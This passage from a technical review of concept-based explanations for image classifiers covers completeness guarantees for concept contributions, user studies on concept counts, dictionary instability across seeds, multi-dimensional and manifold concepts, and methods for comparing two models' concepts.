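In a small example, an activation is (3, 2), and a class has the weights (2, −1) and no constant term. The class score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The dictionary has two concept vectors, (1, 0) for wheels and (1, 1) for wheels on a road. Since (3, 2) = 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), the coefficients are 1 and 2.

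The concepts' weights for the class are 2 for wheels and 2 − 1 = 1 for wheels on a road. Multiplying each concept's coefficient by its weight gives contributions of 1 × 2 = 2 for wheels and 2 × 1 = 2 for wheels on a road, which add up to the score of 4. A reader who sees these contributions as two equal bars would conclude that each concept supplies half of the evidence for the class.

### When the bars account for the whole score

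A weighted sum is attractive because anyone can add up its bars and check the total, which should equal the class score. If it does, no part of the score is missing from the chart. A heatmap has no total to compare with the network's output.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, worked out when this holds. They describe every extraction method as an encoder, which turns an activation into coefficients, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation. The network's score for this approximate activation is the reconstructed score. If the decoder and the rest of the network both consist of weighted sums plus constants, the reconstructed score exactly equals the sum of the contributions and a baseline, which is the score when all coefficients are zero. NMF, PCA, k-means and SAEs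 all have decoders of this kind, however complicated their encoders are.

Under the same conditions, three common ways of measuring a concept's contribution give the same answer. Insertion adds the concept to the baseline, occlusion removes it from the full set, and gradient times input multiplies its coefficient by the score's sensitivity to it. In the example, adding wheels to the baseline raises the score from 0 to 2, and removing them from the full set lowers it from 4 to 2.

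The reconstructed score can still differ from the original one. For a single class explained at the last layer, Kůr and colleagues prove that

typical gap between the scores ≤ ‖w‖ × typical reconstruction error

where ‖w‖ is the length of the class's weight vector and "typical" means the root mean square over images. The weights (2, −1) have a length of about 2.24, so a reconstruction error of 0.5 allows a gap of at most 1.12.

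Kůr and colleagues also tested the theory on a ResNet-50, using ImageNet images and dictionaries of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. For the four methods with suitable decoders, the bars matched the reconstructed score to within 0.00002. Just before the final layer, the gap between the reconstructed and original scores was about a quarter of the bound, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the scores.

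The guarantee covers class scores but not probabilities. Suppose the class with a score of 4 has one rival, whose score is 3 whether or not the two concepts are present. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives the class 73%. Removing either concept lowers this to 27%, a drop of 46 percentage points, and removing both leaves a baseline of 5%. The baseline and the two drops add up to 97%, not 73%. Insertion, which adds each concept to the baseline separately, would give a total of 49%.

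Explanations of earlier layers and methods with a nonlinear decoder have the same difficulty. When Kůr and colleagues used such a decoder with 50 concepts, the bars differed from the reconstructed score by 2.4 points with insertion and 4.5 with occlusion, but by only 0.09 with gradient times input. They also prove a bound for these cases, but it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, which makes it too loose to guarantee much in practice.

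Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the arithmetic and, as Kůr and colleagues point out, doesn't establish that people can understand the concepts. A dictionary of directions that nobody can name would meet the conditions if it reconstructed the activations well.

### Adding up concepts known only from their grids

In an experiment with handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, Kondapaneni and colleagues show an ordinary 5 that the dictionary describes as a weighted sum of two concepts. The grid for one concept shows strangely written 5s and 8s, and the grid for the other shows normal 8s. It is hard to see how any mixture of these would make an ordinary 5. The likely reason for this mismatch is that the concepts also respond to ordinary 5s, but less strongly, so maximum sampling leaves those images out of the grids.

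Readers are also more likely to misread a chart when it contains more concepts. If a reader interprets each concept correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they have a 43% chance of interpreting all eight concepts in a chart correctly.

Kondapaneni and colleagues argue that monosemantic concepts would not remove the problem, because most images contain several concepts and the reader would still have to combine them. They consider this imprecise for one model and essentially impossible when comparing two models whose concepts differ even slightly. The reader would then have to imagine two mixtures and the difference between them.

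The argument is more convincing when the question is how a model represents an image, because the reader then has to imagine the mixture, than when the question is why a class got a high score. To understand a score, the reader only has to add numbers, and "wheels 5, asphalt −0.5" is easy enough to follow if both names are right. The standard 5 illustrates the difficulty, but Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test how well people read such sums.

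### How many concepts people can handle

Real explanations often have far more than two terms. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the objects and parts that people labelled in each image. The fitting procedure penalises long explanations, yet the one for "bedroom" was a weighted sum of 37 concepts. Several established methods choose from sets of 112 to 1,197 concepts.

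Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts people can use. Each person saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, and marked which ones were present. The interface used these marks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and the participant then chose which scene they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

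| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the computer added up the scores, and the last column counts the scene with the highest score as the person's prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues selected photographs for which marking every concept correctly would always lead to the right scene, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake in recognising concepts. These concepts had names, so participants did not have to interpret ambiguous image grids. People who had to recognise machine-discovered concepts in a new image would probably do worse. A chart for a single prediction is easier in one respect, because it already gives the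 coefficients.

The concept explanations had little advantage over example images. Explanations with 8 concepts and example images differed by about 5 percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, and the examples took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their results on time, recognition and preference support this limit, but prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Participants chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing how often each one matched the network. Of these participants, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), people in the 32-concept group saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming.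 Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the study can't show whether performance drops sharply beyond that number.

### What a shorter list leaves out

A chart that shows only the largest contributions loses the format's main advantage, which is that the bars add up to the score. Suppose the five largest bars total 6, and 40 smaller concepts contribute −0.1 each. The score is 2, but the visible bars add up to 6. A single bar for "all other concepts" would correct the total but would not show what those concepts are.

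One can also extract fewer concepts, which moves the missing part of the score into the reconstruction error. In the tests by Kůr and colleagues, both the reconstruction error and the gap between the scores shrank for every method as the dictionary grew from 5 to 50 concepts. However, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), which introduces a faithfulness benchmark called SURF, found that CRAFT and ICE gained little or got worse with more concepts. How much a short list reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the method and on how one measures faithfulness.

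Sometimes the extra concepts are mostly wrong. *Clarity* (2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then calculate the class from them. For one aerial scene of chaparral, a type of shrubland, 13 of the named concepts were present. One model selected 20 concepts, of which 10 were correct, and another selected 54, of which 11 were correct. The longer list had one more correct concept and 33 more wrong ones. This is a single example, but it shows why the wrong concepts need to be counted as well as the correct ones.

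Other methods drop the weights and look for a minimal set of concepts that is enough to produce or change a prediction. Most explanations in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) contain eight concepts or fewer.

### One score, two explanations

A short list of well-understood concepts can still mislead, because the same activation can be split in different ways. In the earlier example, the activation is (3, 2) and the class weights are (2, −1). Replacing "wheels on a road" with a concept for the road alone, (0, 1), gives coefficients of 3 for wheels and 2 for road.

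| Dictionary | Coefficients | Weights for the class | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels (1, 0) and wheels on a road (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Wheels (1, 0) and road (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 2 and −1 | 6 and −2 | 4 |

With the first dictionary, the two concepts appear to support the class equally, while with the second, wheels support it strongly and the road counts against it. The bar for wheels changes from 2 to 6, although the concept vector and its weight stay the same, because a concept's coefficient depends on which other concepts are available to share the activation.

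Both charts are correct, but they describe different changes to the activation. Subtracting "wheels on a road" also removes some of the wheels, leaving (1, 0) and a score of 2. Subtracting "road" leaves (3, 0) and a score of 6. A reader who wants to know what the network would do without the road needs the second chart, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the first.

For this image, the two dictionaries do equally well on the usual checks. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, use two concepts and have no negative coefficients. Other images might distinguish them. If the collection includes an empty road with the activation (0, 1), the first dictionary can represent it only as −1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). NMF does not allow negative coefficients, so the second dictionary would fit better under NMF. But the collection may have no such image if roads appear only under wheels.

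In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) studied when a method is certain to find the true concepts. They assume that a known number of underlying factors generates each image and that the activation is a linear mixture of those factors. PCA recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie in perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent coefficients, allows any directions that can be told apart, but it requires the factors to be independent and at most one of them to follow a normal distribution.

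Visual concepts often violate these conditions. The colours of a bird's wings and head tend to be correlated, and most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. An explanation that isolates darkness reveals the unwanted association, but one that mixes darkness with other features could attribute the prediction to the wrong concept.

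For correlated factors, they propose two methods that rely on another regularity, which is that small changes to different factors tend to affect different pixels, or at least affect the image in unrelated ways. Under that assumption, they prove that the factors can be recovered, except for their order and scale. In experiments, their methods matched the known factors up to 29% better than competing ones. But the theorems assume that there are as many concepts as dimensions in the activation, so they don't cover most SAEs, whose dictionaries are much larger.

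### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Only about half of a TopK SAE's concepts reappear after retraining with a different random seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues report that the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58. Two researchers explaining the same prediction with separately trained SAEs could therefore list different concepts among the most important.

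Their remedy restricts where the concept vectors can go. Fel and colleagues first use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres. Each concept vector must then be a weighted average of these centres, with a small correction:

V = WC + Λ

The rows of C are the fixed centres. The weights in each row of W are zero or positive and add up to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size. Training adjusts W and Λ. For example, with the centres (4, 0) and (2, 2), equal weights give the concept vector (3, 1) before the correction. Without the correction, every concept vector would lie on the line segment between these two centres. The limits on the weights and the correction therefore keep concepts close to activations that really occur.

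This constraint raised the stability score on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93. Fel and colleagues also used collages of four items, such as gems, to test whether the dictionaries recover known objects. The best single concept for each object detected its presence with 94% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary TopK SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for the improved stability. Every run of the archetypal method starts with the same cluster centres as its concept vectors, so the dictionaries are identical before training, whereas ordinary SAEs start from different random vectors. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they gave an ordinary SAE the same start. They used DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, from the example code that Fel and colleagues published.

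| SAE | Distance between runs (0 = identical) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary SAE with a shared starting point was the most stable and explained more variance than the archetypal SAE. In another test, on a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAE random starting points too. The constraint slowed convergence, and after training on 50 million tokens (pieces of text), the archetypal SAE's runs were still 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary SAE.

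Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in how the published code measures similarity. If activations lie far from zero in a common direction, all concept vectors partly point that way and look alike. When they subtracted the mean activation, the average similarity between the cluster centres for DINOv2 fell from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the data, which would prevent this, but the public code doesn't include that step.

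This is good evidence that the shared start accounts for much of the stability. The evidence comes from one class of images and one language model, without a search over training settings, so the constraint may still help elsewhere. The criticism also does not affect the results on the collages.

Using the same starting vectors makes an explanation reproducible, which is useful when several people work on the same model. But the agreement is partly a convention, as if everyone had decided to describe the activation (3, 2) with "wheels" and "road". It doesn't show that this dictionary fits the data better than others, and different starting vectors might lead to different bars.

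### Sparser and more stable dictionaries

Some concepts are more stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a concept reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many concepts returned in nearly every run, a smaller group returned in almost none, and few were in between. Switching off unstable concepts damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many unstable concepts were switched off.

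The unstable vectors differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The SAEs apparently used different axes for that region, much as the two dictionaries for (3, 2) do. Such concepts could therefore be merged into one bar. In the small example, the combined contribution is 4 with either dictionary, while the separate bars differ even in whether they show a concept helping or hurting. The merged bar would be more reliable but less informative, and its region could be hard to illustrate.

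Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled concepts from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as the originals. The drawback is mainly the computation needed to train several SAEs for one stable dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to identify unstable concepts from a single run, which takes less computation. Six statistics from that run ranked a stable concept above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for concept frequency alone and 50% for guessing.

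In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung change the training itself by tying each concept's encoder weights to its concept vector. On a language model, this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike throughout training. Most of this work on stability concerns language models, and researchers have not yet shown that the remedies carry over to vision.

Sparser codes could reduce the number of bars and make them more stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of concepts were stable across seeds when the SAE used 64 concepts at a time, 56% when it used 128, and almost none when it used 256, even after training on a billion tokens.

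Using fewer active concepts makes the reconstruction less accurate, which weakens the guarantee that the bars match the original score. With one active concept per image, the chart would have a single bar and readers would have nothing to add up, but in the CLIP experiments by Pach and colleagues, such an SAE failed to capture most of the variance.

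## Showing one concept at a time in a single model

If an explanation gives each patch only one concept, the reader doesn't have to combine several concepts to interpret the patch. K-means clustering, which ACE used in 2019, works this way. Other methods keep several concepts per image but let each concept have several dimensions, so each concept covers more and fewer are needed.

### One label per patch

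K-means is a form of dictionary learning in which each activation has only one non-zero coefficient, which is always 1. The weighted sum for patch i therefore reduces to aᵢ ≈ vⱼ, where vⱼ is the nearest cluster centre. An SAE with one active concept can scale its single term, but k-means cannot, so all members of a cluster get the same description and, at the last layer, the same reconstructed class score.

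Suppose the k-means centres are (4, 0) for wheels and (0, 2) for road, and a patch that shows both has the activation (3, 2). The patch is 2.2 from the wheel centre and 3 from the road centre, so k-means labels it "wheels". This label is easy to read but omits the road. With the class weights (2, −1), the wheel centre scores 8, while the patch's true score is 4.

Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, measured how much this simplification costs on real activations, in order to choose an extraction method for a graph-based classifier. Their ImageNet data consisted of 2,943 photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles. The results for ResNet-50 were:

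| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Change between data subsets | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| K-means | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| NMF | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Reconstruction error is the length of the part of the activation that the concepts miss, divided by the length of the whole activation. For the patch in the example, it is 2.2 / 3.6, or about 0.62. Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. One active concept out of 25 would give a sparsity of 0.96. In a dictionary of that size, NMF's 0.36 would correspond to an average of 16 active concepts. K-means thus replaces a sum of about 16 terms with a single label, and the error rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

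The gap between k-means and NMF was similar, from 0.08 to 0.10, for two other networks and for photographs of skin lesions. Fel and colleagues had found a gap of 0.09 for ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes. The loss varies between patches, although the average looks modest. A patch that shows a single pattern loses little, whereas a patch with two can lose one of them completely.

K-means did best on the last two measures in the table. Its concepts barely changed when Hossain and colleagues extracted them from different parts of the data, and its reconstructions stayed closest to real activations. Both results make sense, because a cluster centre is an average of many real activations. But as Fel and colleagues point out, k-means reduces the data to a handful of points. With 25 centres, it can describe only 25 different patches.

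Labelling patches instead of whole images loses less information. In a photograph of a van, for example, the labels show which patches contain wheels and which contain road. But each patch still gets only one label, even if it contains several patterns, such as the colour and texture of a feather.

K-means can also assign a weak pattern to the wrong cluster. A faint wheel with the activation (1, 0) is 3 units from the wheel centre but only 2.2 from the road centre, so k-means labels it "road" although it contains no road. Rescaling all activations to the same length before clustering would prevent this error, but it would also discard the strength of each pattern.

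### When the grid is the whole concept

A k-means grid still shows only a few of a cluster's members, so the reader doesn't know what else belongs to the concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues, whose method RDX compares two models, avoid this by defining a concept as a small set of similar images that a person can look at in full, which makes the concept and its explanation the same thing.

Treating the grid of images as the concept itself removes the uncertainty about lower-ranked images, because the concept has no lower-ranked images. It also makes the explanation easier to check. When a grid illustrates a concept vector, the reader has to guess what that direction in activation space stands for. If the grid is the concept, the claim is only that the model represents these images as similar, which anyone can verify by measuring the distances between their activations.

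The claim is also much narrower, because a small set of images doesn't give a rule for deciding whether a new image belongs to the concept. The reader may still wonder why the model represents the images similarly, and graded concepts such as roundness still have to be split into discrete pieces.

### Concepts with several dimensions

The other way to make a concept understandable on its own is to broaden what it covers. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace: a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region that passes through zero. A plane for wheels might have spoked wheels in one direction, plain hubcaps in another and mixtures in between.

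MCD takes the activations at all positions of a late layer, for example for photographs of one class, and groups them by sparse subspace clustering. This technique tries to write each activation as a combination of as few of the others as possible. An activation can be written using others in its subspace, so these combinations show which activations belong together. For instance, the faint wheel (1, 0) is a quarter of the strong wheel (4, 0), so MCD can link the two despite the distance between them. MCD then runs PCA within each cluster and keeps as many directions as seem necessary to describe it. One additional subspace, the orthogonal complement, contains everything perpendicular to all the concepts.

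A new activation splits into one piece for each concept and a remainder, and at the last layer the class score splits in the same way:

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ + a_rest

y = a₁·w + a₂·w + … + aₘ·w + a_rest·w + b

The length of a piece measures how strongly the concept is present, and the piece's dot product with the class weights w is the concept's contribution. Two images can therefore contain a concept equally strongly but differ in its contribution, which a single concept vector does not allow. Suppose the wheel concept covers the first two of three dimensions, and the class weights are (2, −4, 1). Two images with wheel pieces (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) contain the concept equally strongly, since both pieces have a length of about 3.2. But the contributions are 2 and −10, so the first kind of wheel supports the class and the second counts against it.

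For each concept, the reader sees the three test images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. For the image being explained, the reader also sees a map of where the concept is present, a map of where it raises or lowers the class score, and its total contribution. In an example with a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the five concepts as windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The remainder mostly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the score.

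Explanation length was measured as the number of concepts each method needs to cover half the squared length of a class's weight vector. On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average and PCA needed 146.7. MCD's explanations are shorter because each concept contains more directions, 44 on average, so its five or so concepts together used roughly 210 directions, more than PCA did. A variant that finds the clusters with k-means needed 2.7 concepts, with 75 dimensions each, but its concepts looked very broad and were hard to tell apart.

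This makes the choice of example images more important. Three images cannot show the range of a concept with 44 dimensions, and because MCD picks the images with the largest activation, all three may show the same form of the concept. Some of the uncertainty that came from adding up many concepts is now uncertainty about what each concept means.

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matter to the network by painting over each concept's image regions, starting with the concept that contributed most, and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with MCD than with the k-means variant or ACE. Two variants that force concepts to be perpendicular found only one relevant concept per class. In a photograph of a golden retriever, for example, they did not separate the head from the fur. Perpendicular concepts seem poorly suited to parts that usually appear together.

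Even a short list of multi-dimensional concepts can contain large contributions that offset each other. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) applied MCD to SigLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with six concepts for each type of object. For one photograph of a bicycle, a concept that covered the rider and the ground contributed +64 to the score for "vehicle", while two others contributed −140 and −130. Puścian also notes that the decomposition is not unique if the subspaces overlap.

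### Cutting concepts out along object boundaries

MCD's maps are blocky because they follow the network's coarse grid, so a marked region may include half a wheel and some of the road. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, CVPR 2025) introduced HU-MCD to address this problem.

HU-MCD divides 400 images of a class into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts. It keeps the finest division and drops segments that cover less than 1% of the image. It then computes an activation for each segment. To avoid the filler that ACE puts around segments, it passes a mask along with the image through the network being explained, and after the first layer it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. It then applies sparse subspace clustering and then PCA, much as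 MCD does, setting the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image.

The reader sees cut-out segments of whole objects, object parts and surroundings instead of blurry regions. One concept for the class "tailed frog" consists of human hands, which suggests that the network may have learned to associate the frogs with people holding them. Each segment of an image is labeled with its most active concept, so it appears to belong to only that concept, although the contributions of all the concepts and the remainder still add up to the class score.

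Grobrügge and colleagues tested the result with 41 people. In each question, participants saw an image with one region highlighted and grids for five concepts of the same class. They were asked which grid the region belonged to, and could choose up to three grids or none. They then marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method, for a total of 205 answers per method.

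| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable and given a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

Picking a grid at random would be right 20% of the time. The study excluded people who scored below that, which probably raised all three averages a little. Participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but could rarely tell them apart, because several concepts for the same class looked alike.

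HU-MCD's large advantage probably comes from its clean segments, which is also how Grobrügge and colleagues explain it. The result does not show that extra dimensions help readers, because MCD also uses several dimensions per concept and did worse than ACE, which uses k-means and one centre per concept. The task is also fairly narrow, since a person who can match a highlighted wheel to a grid of wheels may not know what else activates the concept or how its activations vary.

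HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues removed concepts from 500 images in order of importance. When they added concepts to a blank image, it did about as well as MCD or better. All the tests used the same ten classes and one network, a ResNet50.

### Concepts as curved families of activations

A subspace is flat, but the activations inside it may form a curve. For instance, the orientation of a curved line returns to its starting point after 360°, so a network could represent it as a circle. A single direction cannot represent a circle, because one orientation is strongest along it.

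Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study such families under the name of manifolds, by which they mean curved structures with few dimensions. They describe an activation as the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds:

a = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, this is the ordinary weighted sum of concept vectors. They found curved families in the language model Llama 3.1 8B for ages, colours and days of the week, among others. They caution that it is an open question whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

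An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of concepts that together reach every point on it, or with many concepts that each cover one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs tend to learn a fragmented mixture of the two. A grid for a single concept may then show only curves at about 30°, without showing that the concept belongs to a larger family. A manifold can also be divided in many equally good ways, which may be one reason SAEs trained with different random seeds find different concepts.

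Block-sparse featurizers give each concept a block of several directions from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained them on DINOv3 in *Structuring Sparsity*, usually with three directions per block. The encoder computes one number per direction, and the norm of the vector formed by a block's numbers measures how strongly the concept is present. The featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the activation from the blocks it kept, as an SAE does with single directions. With one direction per block, the method is essentially a TopK SAE.

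In a block with two directions, the coordinates (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but different angles, so they represent two forms of the concept, equally present. The coordinates (6, 8) have the same angle as (3, 4) and twice the length, so they represent the same form, more strongly present. An SAE coefficient has only one number to represent both strength and form.

Fel and colleagues show each concept with two maps of the image. The first marks in a single colour where the concept is present and how strongly. For the second, they run PCA on the block's contributions across many patches and turn the first three coordinates into amounts of red, green and blue, so a patch's hue indicates its position within the concept. In a block for rabbit faces, for example, the nose and the eyes have different colours. Readers can't interpret the colours without examples, so for a block that covers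 cabbage and cauliflower they also show real patches from different parts of the family. Unlike a grid of top images, this display can show the whole range of the concept.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the method finds manifolds that are really there by building artificial activations from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The three versions of their featurizer reconstructed between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape from a single block. The best single concept in a TopK SAE reconstructed only about 53%, because the SAE had split the shapes into pieces.

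For DINOv3, whose true concepts are unknown, they compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Naming a few blocks takes fewer bits than naming many separate directions. For instance, choosing 2 out of 100 blocks takes about 12 bits, while choosing 6 out of 300 directions takes about 40. But larger blocks need more bits for their coordinates, and the best compromise was two to four directions per block. Blocks allowed 16 directions used only about three on average. This is good evidence that directions come in small groups, though a compact code isn't necessarily understandable.

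The examples with known physical causes are more convincing. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, single neurons and SAE concepts each respond to a narrow range of curve orientations, while one block responds to all of them. For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a cow and a teapot, under a moving simulated sun. One block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the shadows, whichever object was in the scene. The researchers found these two blocks by searching for ones that varied with the light, so the result shows that such concepts exist but not that most blocks have such a clear meaning.

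Readers may also struggle to name what varies inside a block. When Fel and colleagues moved through the blocks of the image generator SDXL, nearby positions produced similar pictures of hats or coffee, but the individual axes of the resulting grid had no meaning of their own. None of these experiments tested whether people interpret the coloured maps correctly.

### The same graded concept in both formats

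The two approaches treat a graded concept, such as the orientation of a curve, differently. If the activations for all orientations form a circle with radius 1, k-means with eight clusters divides it into 45° arcs. Each arc makes a readable grid, but the boundaries between arcs are as arbitrary as they were for roundness. Replacing each activation with the centre of its arc gives a reconstruction error of about 0.22. Sixteen clusters would halve the error but double the number of grids. A block with two directions represents the whole circle exactly and keeps neighbouring orientations together, but the reader has to learn what the positions mean.

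A block would help with roundness only if the model uses different directions for how round a shape is and how clearly it is visible. If a single direction represents both, a medium coefficient could mean a faint circle or a clear shape halfway between a circle and a square, and adding dimensions to the concept would not separate the two cases.

The difference grows when a patch varies in two ways at once. K-means needs 64 clusters to give each combination of eight orientations and eight lighting conditions its own label. Two blocks, one for orientation and one for lighting, can describe the same combinations, but the activation is then the sum of their contributions. Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with MFA, in which each activation comes from a single subspace. MFA recovered only 38% of the variance on the artificial data, where several shapes were present at once. Letting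 the subspaces add up raised this to 88%.

Richer concepts therefore reduce the number of terms in the sum, but more than one remains. In one of the settings that Fel and colleagues tested, 64 blocks were active in each patch, so a full explanation would have to combine 64 concepts and a position within each. A display can leave out all but the strongest concept, as HU-MCD does for its segments, but then a segment in which two concepts are almost equally active looks the same as one that clearly belongs to the first.

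## Comparing two models with a graph of image similarities

Someone choosing between two models, or checking what further training changed, needs to see where the models differ. Two full sets of concepts show this only indirectly, because the reader has to match the concepts in one set to those in the other before seeing any difference.

### Matching concepts from two dictionaries

Concepts from two models have no natural pairing. The models' activations can have different lengths, which prevents a direct comparison of concept vectors, and the order of concepts in each dictionary is arbitrary. Even retraining an SAE on the same model replaces many of the concepts it finds, so a concept that appears in only one dictionary may result from the extraction rather than the model.

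*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that compares two models' concepts by how they respond to the same images. RSVC uses CRAFT to extract ten concepts per class from each model, then computes both models' coefficients for one pooled set of image patches. If two concepts encode the same pattern, their coefficients should rise and fall together across the patches.

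RSVC does not look for a single partner concept, since the other model may spread the pattern over several. It fits a linear regression that predicts the concept coefficients of model 1 from the raw activations of model 2:

A₂W ≈ U₁

A penalty on the size of the weights W keeps most of them at zero. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and true coefficients. A score near 1 means that model 2's activations contain the information in that concept, regardless of which concepts CRAFT extracts from them.

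To check the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two small networks on bird photographs, some of which had a pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a sea duck. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures regardless of species, so it carried no information about the species. The first network learned a concept for the pink square, and the second network's activations could not predict it (a similarity of about 0). Two other concepts had high similarity, so the method found the difference that the researchers had built in.

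Top-scoring images can hide such a mismatch. The regression makes this more likely because squared error penalises mistakes on the largest coefficients most. RSVC therefore shows three grids of patches for each concept: those with the largest true coefficients, those where the prediction is much too high, and those where it is much too low.

One concept that ResNet50 uses for the class "barbell" responds mainly to hands and arms lifting a barbell. The prediction from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, was too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people near the equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S has no feature for "hands lifting weights".

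Most differences were less clear. Across four pairs of models, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, and concepts of medium similarity and medium importance accounted for much of the difference in behaviour. The three grids for such a concept probably look rather alike, and the reader has to work out how they differ.

### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models removes the matching step. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels (ViT). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 concept coefficients. At every training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model turns its activations into coefficients z, and all three decoders reconstruct their own model's activations from z. Each concept therefore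 has the same index in every model, though its concept vector differs. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

A shared index makes it easy to count how often each model uses a concept. Thasarathan and colleagues summarise the counts as the firing entropy,

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the models' shares of all the times the concept is active. A concept that is equally common in all three models scores 1, and one that occurs in a single model scores 0. One that two models use equally and the third never uses scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The observed scores clustered around 1, with more than 1,000 concepts, and around 0.6. Few concepts were specific to one model. The ones that only DINOv2 used included lines converging towards a vanishing point and scenes tilted to the left or right.

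The shared dictionary may understate the differences, because training favours concepts that help reconstruct the activations of all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues compared it with an ordinary SAE trained on each model alone, and counted two concept vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 23% of the concepts had a match for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. They take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Part of the mismatch could come from the instability of ordinary SAEs.

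A universal SAE also keeps the usual format, in which each concept needs example images and each activation is a weighted sum of several concepts.

### Turning distances into a graph of differences

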